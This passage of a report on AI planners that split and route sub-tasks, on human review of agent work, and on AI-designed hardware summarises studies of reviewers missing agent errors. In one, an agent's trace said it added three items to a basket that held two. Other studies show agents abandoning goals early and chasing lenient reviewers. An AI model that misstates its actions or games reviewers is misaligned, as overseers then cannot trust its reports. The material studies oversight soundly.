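A single planner can also be trained both to split a problem and to route the sub-tasks. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to direct seven others, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For each problem, this "Conductor" writes three lists: the instructions for up to five sub-tasks, the model that does each one, and the earlier outputs that each model may see. During training, a plan scored 0 if it was unreadable, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to a right answer. The training used 960 problems and two graphics processors.

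The Conductor averaged 77.3 per cent on seven sets of questions, compared with 74.8 per cent for GPT-5 alone. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, its lead over the best single model fell from 6.8 points when answers were short and reasoning was minimal to 1 point when every model could reason at length. Part of the Conductor's advantage may therefore come from extra reasoning that a strong model can also do by itself.

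The Conductor's training reward ignores price, so it doesn't guarantee a low running cost. Nielsen and colleagues describe one trained router as the only multi-agent alternative that costs less to run, but their detailed figures show that another, MasRouter, was also cheaper, at 1.3 cents per question against the Conductor's 2.4 cents. The Conductor used far fewer tokens than MasRouter, but they were more expensive. It was also much more accurate, at 72.4 per cent against 56.9 per cent, so it would often be worth the extra cent.

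*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) includes cost in the planner's reward. The reward for a correct answer also reflects the money spent, the time taken and the user's preferences about tools, such as keeping confidential files on the company's own machines. Wrong answers get no reward, so the planner can't gain by saving money or time at the expense of correctness.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter planner scored 37.1 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, while GPT-5 with search and a code interpreter scored 35.1 per cent. Across this exam and a set of research questions, the planner cost an average of 9.2 cents and took 8.2 minutes per question, compared with 30.2 cents and 19.8 minutes for GPT-5. On customer-service tasks, the planner scored 80.2 per cent. Su and colleagues measured 77.7 per cent for GPT-5 on these tasks, but OpenAI had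 reported 84.2 per cent for it on the same benchmark.

A reward given only at the end of a long plan gives little information about which decisions were good. In *E³-Orch*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) therefore go back to a decision, try a different one from the same point, and compare what follows. They reward success, lower cost than the alternatives, and plans that a program can run. Because a single success could be luck, the reward for success also depends on the number of attempts. One success in one attempt earns 0.83, while four in four earn 0.996.

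E³-Orch beat the strongest rival on each of seven benchmarks by 0.7 to 3.8 points. Without the cost reward, the models it directed used 24 to 82 per cent more tokens and did slightly worse. During training, the planner's share of calls to the cheaper worker rose from 59 to 75 per cent on maths problems but fell from 55 to 32 per cent on simulated household tasks.

Companies now sell such planners. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* announces a product based partly on the Conductor and claims that its larger version matches Anthropic's Fable 5, although it cannot call Fable 5. An earlier table from Sakana AI shows a smaller benefit, with the product scoring 0.7 to 0.8 points above the best single model listed on each of three benchmarks. One of these has 198 science questions, so the gain there is one or two questions.

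### Does the planner or the worker matter more?

Cursor's test leaves this open because no graded run kept the same planner and changed only the worker. Su and colleagues changed only the planner, giving each one the same set of models and tools. The table shows some of their results, with costs averaged over the exam and the research questions.

| Planner | Humanity's Last Exam | Cost per question |
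|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.7% | 19.7¢ |
| GPT-5 | 21.2% | 17.8¢ |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.6% | 27.6¢ |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34.6% | 52.5¢ |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 37.1% | 9.2¢ |

Scores varied by 17 points depending on which model was the planner, and general ability didn't predict which would do best. Qwen3-8B is far weaker than GPT-5 but beat it as a planner, probably because it passed most of the hard work to GPT-5. As the planner, GPT-5 scored much lower than the 35.1 per cent it got with only the basic tools.

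The choice of worker model can affect results even more than the planning method. Liu and colleagues kept their planner and replaced a small 2024 model with GPT-5-mini as the worker. Their score on GAIA, a test of research tasks, rose from 20.5 to 45.7 per cent, a gain of about 25 points. When all the trained planning methods used GPT-5-mini as the worker, their scores ranged from 31.2 to 45.7 per cent, a spread of 14.5 points. However, the two workers differed greatly in ability, and all the trained planners started from the same small model.

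The planner's instructions matter as well as its choice of workers. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a smaller Conductor, with 3 billion parameters. It learned to pick the same workers in the same proportions as the larger one but scored lower on programming problems, and they attribute the gap to worse instructions. The best model for planning may not be the best for execution. On these problems, the larger Conductor did best when Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 planned the solution and GPT-5 wrote the code, and far worse when GPT-5 had a planning role.

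These results suggest using a stronger model in whichever role most limits the system's performance. A better planner can't make up for a worker that fails most sub-tasks, and there is little benefit in improving a worker that the planner never calls.

### What a planner knows about other models

The expected-cost rule depends on each model's chance of failure, which the planner has to estimate. A planner is *calibrated* if its estimates match what happens, so that about 90 per cent of the sub-tasks it gives a 90 per cent chance of success do succeed. Overconfidence can be expensive. Suppose the planner in the first example estimates that the $1 worker is right 98 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 90 per cent. If failures go undetected, the planner calculates an expected cost of $21 for the worker and chooses it over the frontier model at $30, but the worker's true expected cost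 is $101.

Untrained planners seem to have little information about other models, or to use it poorly. Su and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B a choice of four models for 300 exam questions and told them to get the best results at the lowest cost. Despite the instruction about cost, GPT-5 chose itself or GPT-5-mini in 98 per cent of cases, and Qwen3-8B chose GPT-5, the strongest model, in 73 per cent. The test didn't record stated confidence, so it can't show whether the planners misjudged the other models or ignored the differences between them.

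A planner can read a description of each model, but the description needs to be based on evidence. Su and colleagues had a language model write a description of each worker model after seeing that worker's attempts at ten tasks. The description of Qwen3-32B, for example, lists biology as a strength and chemical names as a weakness. Ten tasks can reveal large differences between models, but they are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. If a model solves eight of ten, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. Distinguishing a worker that is right 90 per cent of the time from one that is right 98 per cent of the time takes roughly 140 trials of each.

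Model descriptions help a planner use unfamiliar models. When Su and colleagues replaced the language models their planner could call with ones it had not seen in training, it still beat six untrained planners on all three benchmarks. But its exam score fell from 37.1 to 22.0 per cent, and its cost rose from 9.2 to 34.8 cents. The new set didn't include GPT-5, so weaker models, worse routing or both could have lowered the score.

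Liu and colleagues' planner improved when they added a third worker model, and also when they gave it more detail about each worker. MasRouter lost 7.8 to 9 points under the same changes. A company that often changes its models should therefore retest its router after each change, even if the new model is better than the old ones.

The planner can also keep a record of which models pass which checks, sorted by kind of sub-task. For the pump housing, this would show how often each model's wall layouts pass the stress simulation. If the checks miss some of a model's errors, the record will make that model look better than it is. The planner also has to occasionally try models it doesn't usually choose, or it won't find out when one of them has improved.

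### When a specialist is worth calling

General frontier models have often made open specialist models unnecessary for common kinds of maths and programming. The trained planner in *ToolOrchestra* could call two models built for maths and one built for coding. It used the maths models about once in ten tasks and the coding model about once in five, but called GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini more than three times per task. The specialists dated from 2024, so this is weak evidence about newer ones. Ding and colleagues found in delegation tests that giving a general model a specialist's role doesn't necessarily help either.

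A specialist language model can still be worth using if it is good enough and much cheaper, as Composer 2.5 was for Cursor. Small models can also be better than large ones at meeting narrow requirements. When GPT-5 made the final check on several problems in a coding benchmark, it broke the benchmark's strict format rules. The Conductor solved those problems by giving the final check to Qwen3-32B or a small DeepSeek model instead.

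A specialist's advantage is clearest when it isn't a language model, as with a solver or the conventional planner that beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in one domain of the earlier planning tests. A specialist may also have data or tools that a general model lacks, which is one argument for chip-design models such as GPT-Synopsys. Before paying for a specialist model, a company can run it and a general model on the same past sub-tasks and compare their expected costs, including the cost of errors the company's checker misses.

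## Sending sub-tasks to people

A planner may send a sub-task to a person because the person knows more than the model, can check what no program can, or has the authority to decide. The same comparison of costs can favour a person over every available model, but it can miss these reasons because the person is treated only as a slow, expensive model that should return a right answer.

### What the planner needs from a person

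In the pump project, a foundry engineer may know from experience that an alloy shrinks more than the casting simulation predicts. A mechanic can tell whether the service instructions make sense. The safety engineer has to sign off on the housing because the law or the company requires a named person to do it. The table shows how the request should differ in each case.

| Why the planner asks | What the person receives | What the person returns | What counts as success |
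|---|---|---|---|
| They know more | The problem, at first without the model's answer | An answer | The answer is right |
| They can check what no program can | The output, its criterion and the original request | A verdict that says where any fault is | They miss few errors and reject little good work |
| They hold the authority | The options, with their costs and risks | A decision under their own name | The right person decided, knew the facts and could have refused |

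When the planner asks someone for their knowledge, it should hold back the model's answer, because people tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen. A reviewer has to see the output, and also needs the original request in case the criterion leaves something out.

When a decision requires the service manager's authority, a model's prediction would not count as the company's decision, even if the model predicted the manager's choices correctly 95 per cent of the time. The person must also be able to refuse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns against creating a *moral crumple zone*, in which an expert has no meaningful control over the outcome and is there only to absorb the blame. The safety engineer would be in that position if she received the leak-test report an hour before production started and could not stop the line.

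One person can fill all three roles, but a single "Approve" button doesn't record which question they answered. If the safety engineer presses it, she may mean that someone ran the leak test properly, that she accepts the remaining risk, or both. The planner should ask her about the test and the risk separately.

### When the person is likely to do better

*Learning to defer* is a way to decide when to ask for someone's knowledge. Developers train a model on past cases that record both its own answers and people's, so that it learns which cases to answer and which to pass on. Let m be the model's chance of being right, h the person's chance, c the cost of asking, and L the cost of a wrong answer. The model's expected cost is (1 − m)L and the person's is c + (1 − h)L, so the person is the cheaper choice if

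h − c/L > m

Suppose asking an engineer costs €40 and a wrong answer costs €1,000, so c/L is 0.04. If the engineer is right 90 per cent of the time and the model 80 per cent, the planner should ask the engineer, because 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.86, which is more than 0.80. If the model is right 88 per cent of the time, the planner should leave the sub-task with the model, even though the engineer is slightly more accurate. If a wrong answer would cost €10,000, c/L falls to 0.004, and the planner should ask the engineer in both cases.

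This differs from the earlier rule of sending a sub-task to a person whenever the model's chance of success falls below a threshold. A model may have only a 55 per cent chance of forecasting year-nine demand correctly, but if the company's analyst has a 50 per cent chance, asking her costs money and makes a correct forecast less likely.

Deferral can also make the team more accurate than either member. Suppose 60 of 100 sub-tasks are routine and 40 are unusual. The model gets 95 per cent of the routine ones right and 60 per cent of the unusual ones, while the person gets 75 and 85 per cent. Alone, the model gets 81 right and the person 79. If the model passes on exactly the unusual ones, they get 91 right together. If it passes on 40 at random, they get about 80, so the whole benefit comes from choosing the right sub-tasks to pass on.

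The planner needs records of how well each person does on each kind of sub-task. These are harder to collect than a model's results, because an engineer can't practically repeat the same job many times, as a model can. A person's success rate may also fall late in the day or when the queue is long. If the planner sends people only the hard cases, as it should, their past results on ordinary work may overestimate how well they will do.

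### Experiments on who should delegate

Fügener and colleagues (2022) had people and an AI system classify images. The system was more accurate than the people, but the two together did better than the system alone when the system chose which images to pass to people, even if those people classified poorly. People did not benefit when they chose which images to pass to the system. They were willing to use the system, but they couldn't tell which images they were likely to get wrong.

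In an experiment with 196 participants, Hemmer and colleagues (2023) found that people classified images more accurately and were more satisfied when an AI system chose which images to give them. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) notes that this held whether or not participants knew the system was delegating to them. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the improvement to participants' greater confidence in their ability to do the task.

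These results support letting the planner decide when to ask, but an image classifier gives a probability for each label, which can be a useful guide to its errors. Planners may lack this advantage. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report from their earlier tests that frontier models are still poor at telling whether they have succeeded at a task, even though they succeed more often than before. A planner with this weakness will delegate the wrong sub-tasks, much as the people in the 2022 experiment did.

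More recent work suggests that people haven't become much better at delegating to AI. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants who were more comfortable delegating beforehand tended to be more confident in their finished output (a correlation of 0.68), but their comfort had no significant correlation with how complete or valid the output was.

Adding a person can also make the result worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI system and to hurt where the system was better. As models improve, a company should therefore retest whether its experts still add accuracy on each kind of sub-task. Even where they don't, it may still need them for their authority to make decisions.

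### How people miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for other evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related problem in 36 people who completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code either was correct, contained a defect that the automatic checks missed, or visibly failed those checks. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the defects that had passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could expose the defect, and some saw such evidence and misread it.

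In a planner's workflow, an output usually reaches a reviewer only after it has passed every automatic check, so any remaining fault is one the checks missed. The reviewer also sees that the checks passed, which makes the output look safer. In earlier interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person said they didn't look closely at an agent's work "unless it is not working". Another became more careful after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

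One response is to show reviewers how the agent worked. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise the work while it happens. But the *trace*, the record of an agent's steps, can be long and tedious to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 people and a web-browsing agent.

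In the first study, people could watch the agent, correct it and read its trace, yet 16 of 31 completed attempts at three set tasks ended with a wrong result. Ordering a pizza, the simplest task, went wrong in one of nine attempts, while working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes went wrong in ten of twelve. The person whose pizza order was wrong had read in the trace that the agent added three items to the basket, and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

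The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished trace. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary based on the task's specification. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. A sensible list of steps can hide that the agent carried one out badly.

The last study tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy didn't improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent than people using the old display. The study had only twelve participants, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a review screen by how quickly or confidently people use it.

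*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) cites earlier findings that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and that people verify only when it takes little effort. A drawing that marks the point of highest stress in a pump housing and links to the simulation result is therefore more useful to a reviewer than a paragraph on why the walls are thick enough.

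In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both people and models looked for planted errors in chains of reasoning, and both found omissions the hardest to detect. A contradiction is visible in the text, but noticing an omission requires knowing what should have been there. Dropped constraints are a common fault in plans, and a model judge and a human reviewer may both miss the same one. A reviewer who works through the original request line by line has a better chance of catching it than one who starts from the plan.

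### Editing a plan before it runs

If people struggle to check finished work, they might do better by correcting the plan first. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The six tasks included booking flights and making credit card payments. About half the participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps in the agent's plan, while the others could only read it. Some people in each group could also correct the agent as it carried out the plan.

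The researchers had rated three of the original plans perfect and three flawed. Among people who couldn't edit, 3 to 21 per cent of each group distrusted any given flawed plan, while at least 81 per cent trusted each perfect one. Their judgements were right about half the time, the same score they would have got by trusting all six plans.

That comparison is a little harsh, because flawed plans could still work. One led to the right result in 78 per cent of cases when the agent ran it without help. In the clearest failure, a plan put two transactions into a single step, and the agent carried out only one. The unedited plan never succeeded, yet 80 to 89 per cent of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it. Splitting the step would have fixed the plan, but only 10 to 13 per cent of the people who could edit it reached the right result.

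Editing also made good plans worse. Plans that began with a rating of 5 out of 5 had average ratings between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. The success rate of one of these plans fell from about 92 to about 79 per cent. Participants deleted steps 394 times but split them only 126 times.

Correcting the agent as it worked helped most when people had a specific mistake to catch. In one task, the plan was right but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from about 5 per cent to about 22 per cent when people could intervene. Across all six tasks, people who could both edit and intervene succeeded 56 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for those who could do neither, and they reported a higher mental load. A planner should probably ask a person to make a particular choice, such as which itinerary to book, rather than to improve the whole plan.

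### How much reviewers can handle

Careful review also takes time. Suppose a planner creates 400 sub-tasks a day and escalates 10 per cent of them to people, who spend 30 minutes on each. The 40 escalations take 20 hours, enough to fill the eight-hour days of two and a half reviewers. If people can review carefully for only five hours a day, four reviewers are needed.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* relates this to *span of control*, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. It calls for finding out how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or an unacceptable error rate. This number will differ between fields, and sensitive work justifies more reviewers per agent than routine work.

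*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a business software company whose output grew faster than its capacity for review. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked its engineers to double the number of *pull requests* they completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

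The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The next table shows how the company coped.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
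| Human approval without comments | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Almost all the extra human reviewing therefore left no sign of close reading. An approval without comments may still follow a careful check, but the number of careful checks per person doesn't seem to have grown.

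The same growth in the 400-task example would mean 1,240 sub-tasks a day, 124 escalations and 62 hours of review. With 3.75 reviewers, the company would have only 30 hours, or about 14.5 minutes for each escalation. To keep reviews at 30 minutes each, it would have to escalate fewer than 5 per cent of sub-tasks, which is safe only if the planner can identify which sub-tasks don't need review.

Quality did not visibly collapse at the software company. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have replaced people well, or some of the human reviews may never have caught much. But He and colleagues point out that their measures miss live incidents, defects that nobody has reversed, and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company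 was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limits on its use, so other companies may see different results.

A company can decide in advance which work may skip human review, so that this doesn't depend on how long the review queue is. It should also count reviews with comments separately from bare approvals. Otherwise, if it sets a target for the number of finished sub-tasks, it won't notice when people start approving sub-tasks without reading them.

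### Experts and finished research

In some fields, the important question is whether the work was worth doing that way, which a passing test can't show. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished research papers on AI and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model that works with tables of data could detect that new data differ from what it expects. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

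The agents did all the engineering except for fixing one software bug, which the researchers did. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Yet the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could exist, which wouldn't follow even if the code ran perfectly.

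This is a good example of experts finding faults that mechanical checks had missed, but AI reviewers found many of them too. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. It criticised hand-picked data and weak tests, as the authors did. But it listed these among many minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents also gave too much weight to one lenient reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

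The experts helped mainly by telling fatal faults from small ones, and they would have been more useful earlier. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and one stopped exploring after five hours although it had planned to spend about 42. An expert who spent half an hour with each agent at that point might have prevented days of wasted work. It would make sense for a planner to ask an expert when it is about to abandon a main goal, or when several revisions have failed for the same reason.

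Some faults needed no expert at all. Both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, which a script could have detected.

Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that an AI system had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. A second run on one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had most of the same faults.

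### Keeping reviewers in practice

Experts can judge this kind of work because they have done it themselves. The authors in that experiment had spent months on the same questions. If agents take over the routine work, reviewers may lose the skill that makes their judgement valuable. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of the ironies of automation. People have to take over when a machine fails, but they have had little practice because it usually works.

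There is some evidence of this from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or changes in workload may explain part of the drop.

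*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes occasionally giving people work that the system would otherwise send to an agent, purely to maintain their skills. It also proposes that experts write down their reasons, or imagine in advance how a decision might fail. For junior staff, it suggests tracking each person's abilities and choosing sub-tasks slightly beyond them. An agent would provide templates at first and gradually withdraw them. Without these measures, a company that automates all its simple work would have no way to train its future reviewers.

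Assigning tasks to people for practice can be criticized as busywork, as in The Decoder's headline *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*. The customer may get work that costs more, takes longer and contains more errors than an agent's version. People who know that a machine could have done the job may not put much effort into it. Practice also takes time from reviewers who already have too little. In the 400-task example, one hour of practice a day for each reviewer would raise the number of reviewers needed from 2.5 to about 2.9.

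The company can avoid much of the risk to quality by giving the same sub-task to a person and an agent, comparing the results and using the better one. The person then practises on real work, and a slow or mistaken answer doesn't delay the project. The comparison also provides the record of people's success rates that learning to defer requires. The reviewer still has to spend the hour, and the practice won't help if the sub-tasks are too easy to require the judgement people would need in a real failure.

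## Redesigning products and chips

Product design is a demanding test of splitting work into sub-tasks and checking them, because engineers usually learn how good a review was when the parts come back from the factory, and by then a mistake has cost money. The most detailed recent examples involve small electronic devices and parts of computer chips, and most of the accounts come from the companies whose models did the work.

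### A device designed in under a week

On 3 November 2026, OpenAI published *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, a post about using its models for mechanical design, electronics and simulation. Its main example is a small device for talking to Codex, the company's coding agent. Diario TI's *OpenAI usó GPT-6 Astra para diseñar un dispositivo de hardware* reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote the requirements, designed the case and its internal supports, chose the components, laid out the circuit board and wrote the firmware (the software built into the device). The design took less than a week, and an outside manufacturer made a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

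Two OpenAI employees ran this as a side project. Innovation Post reports that they never edited Astra's files directly, but guided each revision and checked the result. The design needed several revisions before the manufacturer could build it. Astra had not consistently allowed for tolerances or for what the available machines could do, and it had left out details people needed to assemble the parts.

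These faults are mismatches between the design and what the factory can make. A case can have the intended shape and still need more accuracy than the manufacturer can deliver. Suppose the design needs every screw hole within 0.05 mm of its planned position, but the factory can only guarantee 0.1 mm. A script that compares the two numbers would find the problem before anyone ordered parts, but only if the planner had asked the factory for its limits when writing the success criteria.

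Missing assembly details are harder to find because nothing in the drawing looks wrong. One possible check is to give a second model only the drawings and parts list and ask it to write the assembly instructions. Wherever it has to guess, the drawings probably leave something out. This check costs much less than a failed prototype, but it can miss gaps because the second model may guess without marking the guess in its output.

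Anthropic published a similar account on 9 November. Diario TI's *Claude pasa del código al hardware* describes three devices that Claude Fable 5.2 designed from short briefs: a speakerphone, a home voice assistant and a handheld virtual pet. Engineers at Diode Computers, which designs and makes circuit boards, built the prototypes without having to correct the circuits. The devices still worked weeks later.

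With earlier Claude models, Diode had designed many boards that were 95 per cent complete but unusable. A board with 190 of its 200 connections may not work at all, because one missing power line can stop the whole board. The earlier models also rarely reviewed their own work, even when the components were obviously in places that would make the wiring impossible to finish.

Fable 5.2 changed its approach when this happened. On the speakerphone, it moved signals to different pins on two chips so that the copper tracks under the touch controls could run in one layer without crossing. If the planner had given the circuit diagram to one specialist and the layout to another, the first might have settled the pin assignments and left the second with tracks that had to cross. A planner that splits this work should let the layout specialist ask for different pins, and should then recheck the firmware,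 which also depends on them.

### How much a success story can show

OpenAI and Anthropic chose which projects to describe, so these accounts are weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. Suppose a model completes a device like these in one attempt out of five, and ten teams each try once. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The company could then publish a true account of that success, and the account would look the same if the model succeeded nine times out of ten.

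The week also doesn't show how much time Astra saved, because nobody gave the same brief to two engineers without it. OpenAI reports that its hardware and infrastructure teams used 23 times as many tokens in October as in February, but Diario TI points out that this measures how much the teams used the models, not what they gained.

Fable 5.2's devices are working prototypes that are still far from finished products. They still need electrical validation, heat tests, antenna tuning and certification, according to menow.fr's *Claude a conçu trois appareils électroniques*. Diode has a commercial relationship with Anthropic, so its engineers were not independent judges.

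The failures in these accounts are easier to believe than the successes, because a developer has little reason to invent them. OpenAI's admission about tolerances and assembly also shows other companies which checks they should add first. To learn how common such failures are, they need a set of problems that the developer didn't choose.

### Right parts in the wrong places

BenchCAD 2.0 comes closer to this. It tests *computer-aided design* (CAD), which means describing parts and assemblies in files that other software can measure or manufacture. Its main set has 100 private problems of six kinds, including making parts from drawings with dimensions, assembling parts that are supplied or that the model has to rebuild, reconstructing objects from three-dimensional views, and working out the connections on a circuit board.

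In the developers' report of 12 October, which Innovation Post summarises, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.59 out of 1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.57 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.41, all at their maximum reasoning settings. A program, not a language model, scores each answer by comparing it with reference data for the shape of the parts, their position in the assembly and the electrical connections. Since the score combines these measurements, 0.59 doesn't mean that 59 per cent of the designs would work.

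Of the part types that scored zero in assemblies, 83 to 96 per cent, depending on the model, had the correct geometry but were in the wrong place.

A correctly shaped part can score 0 on *intersection over union*, a common measure of shape, if it is in the wrong place. The measure is the volume two objects share divided by the total volume they cover together. If a 20 mm cube is 5 mm out of place along one edge, it shares three-quarters of its volume with the correct cube and scores 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. At 22 mm out of place, the cubes no longer overlap and the score is 0. If a program first moves the two cubes to the same position, the score is 1. A scorer that measures the parts both before and after aligning them can therefore tell a misplaced part from a badly shaped one.

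Scores are much higher for single parts. *BenchCAD* (2026), which introduced the first version of the test in May, reports that small models trained for the purpose reach about 92 per cent on this measure when they rebuild simple parts from older collections. A planner that judged its workers on single parts would therefore overestimate how well they handle assemblies.

In one BenchCAD 2.0 problem, Astra had to build a rotary clamping mechanism with 36 jaws. It modelled two possible positions for the jaws and submitted the wrong one, so every jaw was 22 mm out of place. A checker that received the jaws one at a time would have found no fault in any of them. The error came from a single decision about how the jaws relate to the rest of the mechanism, which a sub-task covering only a jaw would not include.

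With only two candidates left, the planner could have chosen between them by computing the gap between opposite jaws in each version and comparing it with the drawing. It could also have checked whether any two solid parts overlap, although a misplaced part in empty space would pass that test. The interface for each jaw therefore needs to state the jaw's position as well as its shape.

*CADEngBench* (2026), another CAD test, tests models on this kind of interface. For each of 150 pairs of parts, a model must identify the type of joint (such as rigid, hinged or sliding), the faces or edges that meet, and the joint's position and direction. A planner could record the same three things for every connection in an assembly before assigning the parts.

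Astra did worse on the electrical example, a board with 101 components. It merged the 3.3-volt supply, the 5-volt supply, the ground and another supply line, VDD, into one *net*, a group of points that the board's wiring joins together. Joining a supply to ground is a short circuit, so the board could not work even if Astra had identified every component correctly.

It takes very few mistakes to cause this. If the 5-volt net has 15 points and ground has 40, one wrong wire between them merges them into a single net of 55 points. Three wrong wires can merge four nets. Someone who checks a random sample of the wires will probably miss all three.

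A script can find the fault by grouping all the points that are wired together and rejecting any group that contains two supplies the design should keep apart. This takes a fraction of a second on a board of this size. BenchCAD reports that the models had not run specific checks for short circuits and missing connections. A planner would make these checks a separate sub-task on the finished board, because no single component contains the information required.

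Newer models have improved on these scores. OpenAI reported on 3 November that an unreleased internal model had scored 0.875 on BenchCAD 2.0, though that figure comes only from the company. *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.754 on version 2.1 with the standard harness and 0.835 with Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. Fable 5.1 had scored 0.444 with Claude Code. BenchCAD's developers warn against comparing scores between versions 2.0 and 2.1 or between different harnesses.

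Stevenson attributes the improvement partly to the model's ability to inspect its work, discard a failing layout and try again. If so, part of the gain comes from the kind of checking that was missing in October. Checking and retrying take time. With BenchCAD 2.0's harness, Astra cost an average of $11 per problem and typically took 62 minutes, while Claude Opus 5.5 cost $28 and took 224 minutes for a slightly lower score.

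### Rewriting a chip one block at a time

Chip designers have a much stronger check for some kinds of work. They describe a circuit in code, and software turns that code into a layout of *standard cells*, the small ready-made circuits that fill much of a chip. They divide the code into blocks, such as an adder or a multiplier. In a November 2026 post, OpenAI describes how its models rewrote such blocks for its own chip, Jalapeño, and for AMD processors.

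The work on AMD's chips follows the planner's cycle closely. A model rewrites the code for one block, then uses tools from Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, to verify that the block behaves as before. The tools also measure how the rewrite affects power, performance and area, but saving area doesn't make up for failing the first check.

*Equivalence checking* is the standard way to prove that two circuits behave identically. OpenAI doesn't name the method its model used, but Synopsys sells a tool for this. A very small circuit shows the idea. Suppose a block computes

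(a and b) or (a and c)

The expression "(a and b) or (a and c)" needs three logic gates, but "a and (b or c)" needs only two. Each of the three inputs can be 0 or 1, which gives eight combinations, and the two expressions agree on all eight. A company can therefore use the smaller one.

Trying every combination soon becomes impossible. A block that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to try at a billion a second. An equivalence checker instead gives both circuits the same unknown input and uses a solver to look for a value that makes their outputs differ. If the solver finds one, the model gets an exact example of what it broke. If it proves none exists, the circuits are equivalent. The solver may also run out of time, as often happens with multipliers, in which case the planner has to treat the block as unproved.

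An equivalence checker would reject a rewrite that changed even the last digit of a result, whether or not anyone using the chip would notice. Adding three decimal fractions in a different order can cause such a change, because computers round after each operation. An engineer who can accept the difference has to write a weaker criterion that allows it.

Equivalence checking suits splitting for two reasons. First, the planner doesn't have to list every requirement for a block, because the old block already defines everything the new one must do. Second, the results combine, so if 50 agents each rewrite a different block and each new block is equivalent to the old one, the chip still computes the same things. In terms of assume-guarantee contracts, each new block refines the old one, so nobody has to recheck the logic of the neighbouring blocks.

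One exception is a multiplier in Jalapeño, which OpenAI's model redesigned to use about 15 per cent less area and to deliver its result after one clock cycle instead of two. The new block is not equivalent to the old one cycle by cycle, so the checker has to compare results that arrive at different times. The change also affects the interface, because the surrounding circuits must be able to take the result earlier. A redesigned adder also uses about 15 per cent less area, but its timing is unchanged, so it is simpler to check.

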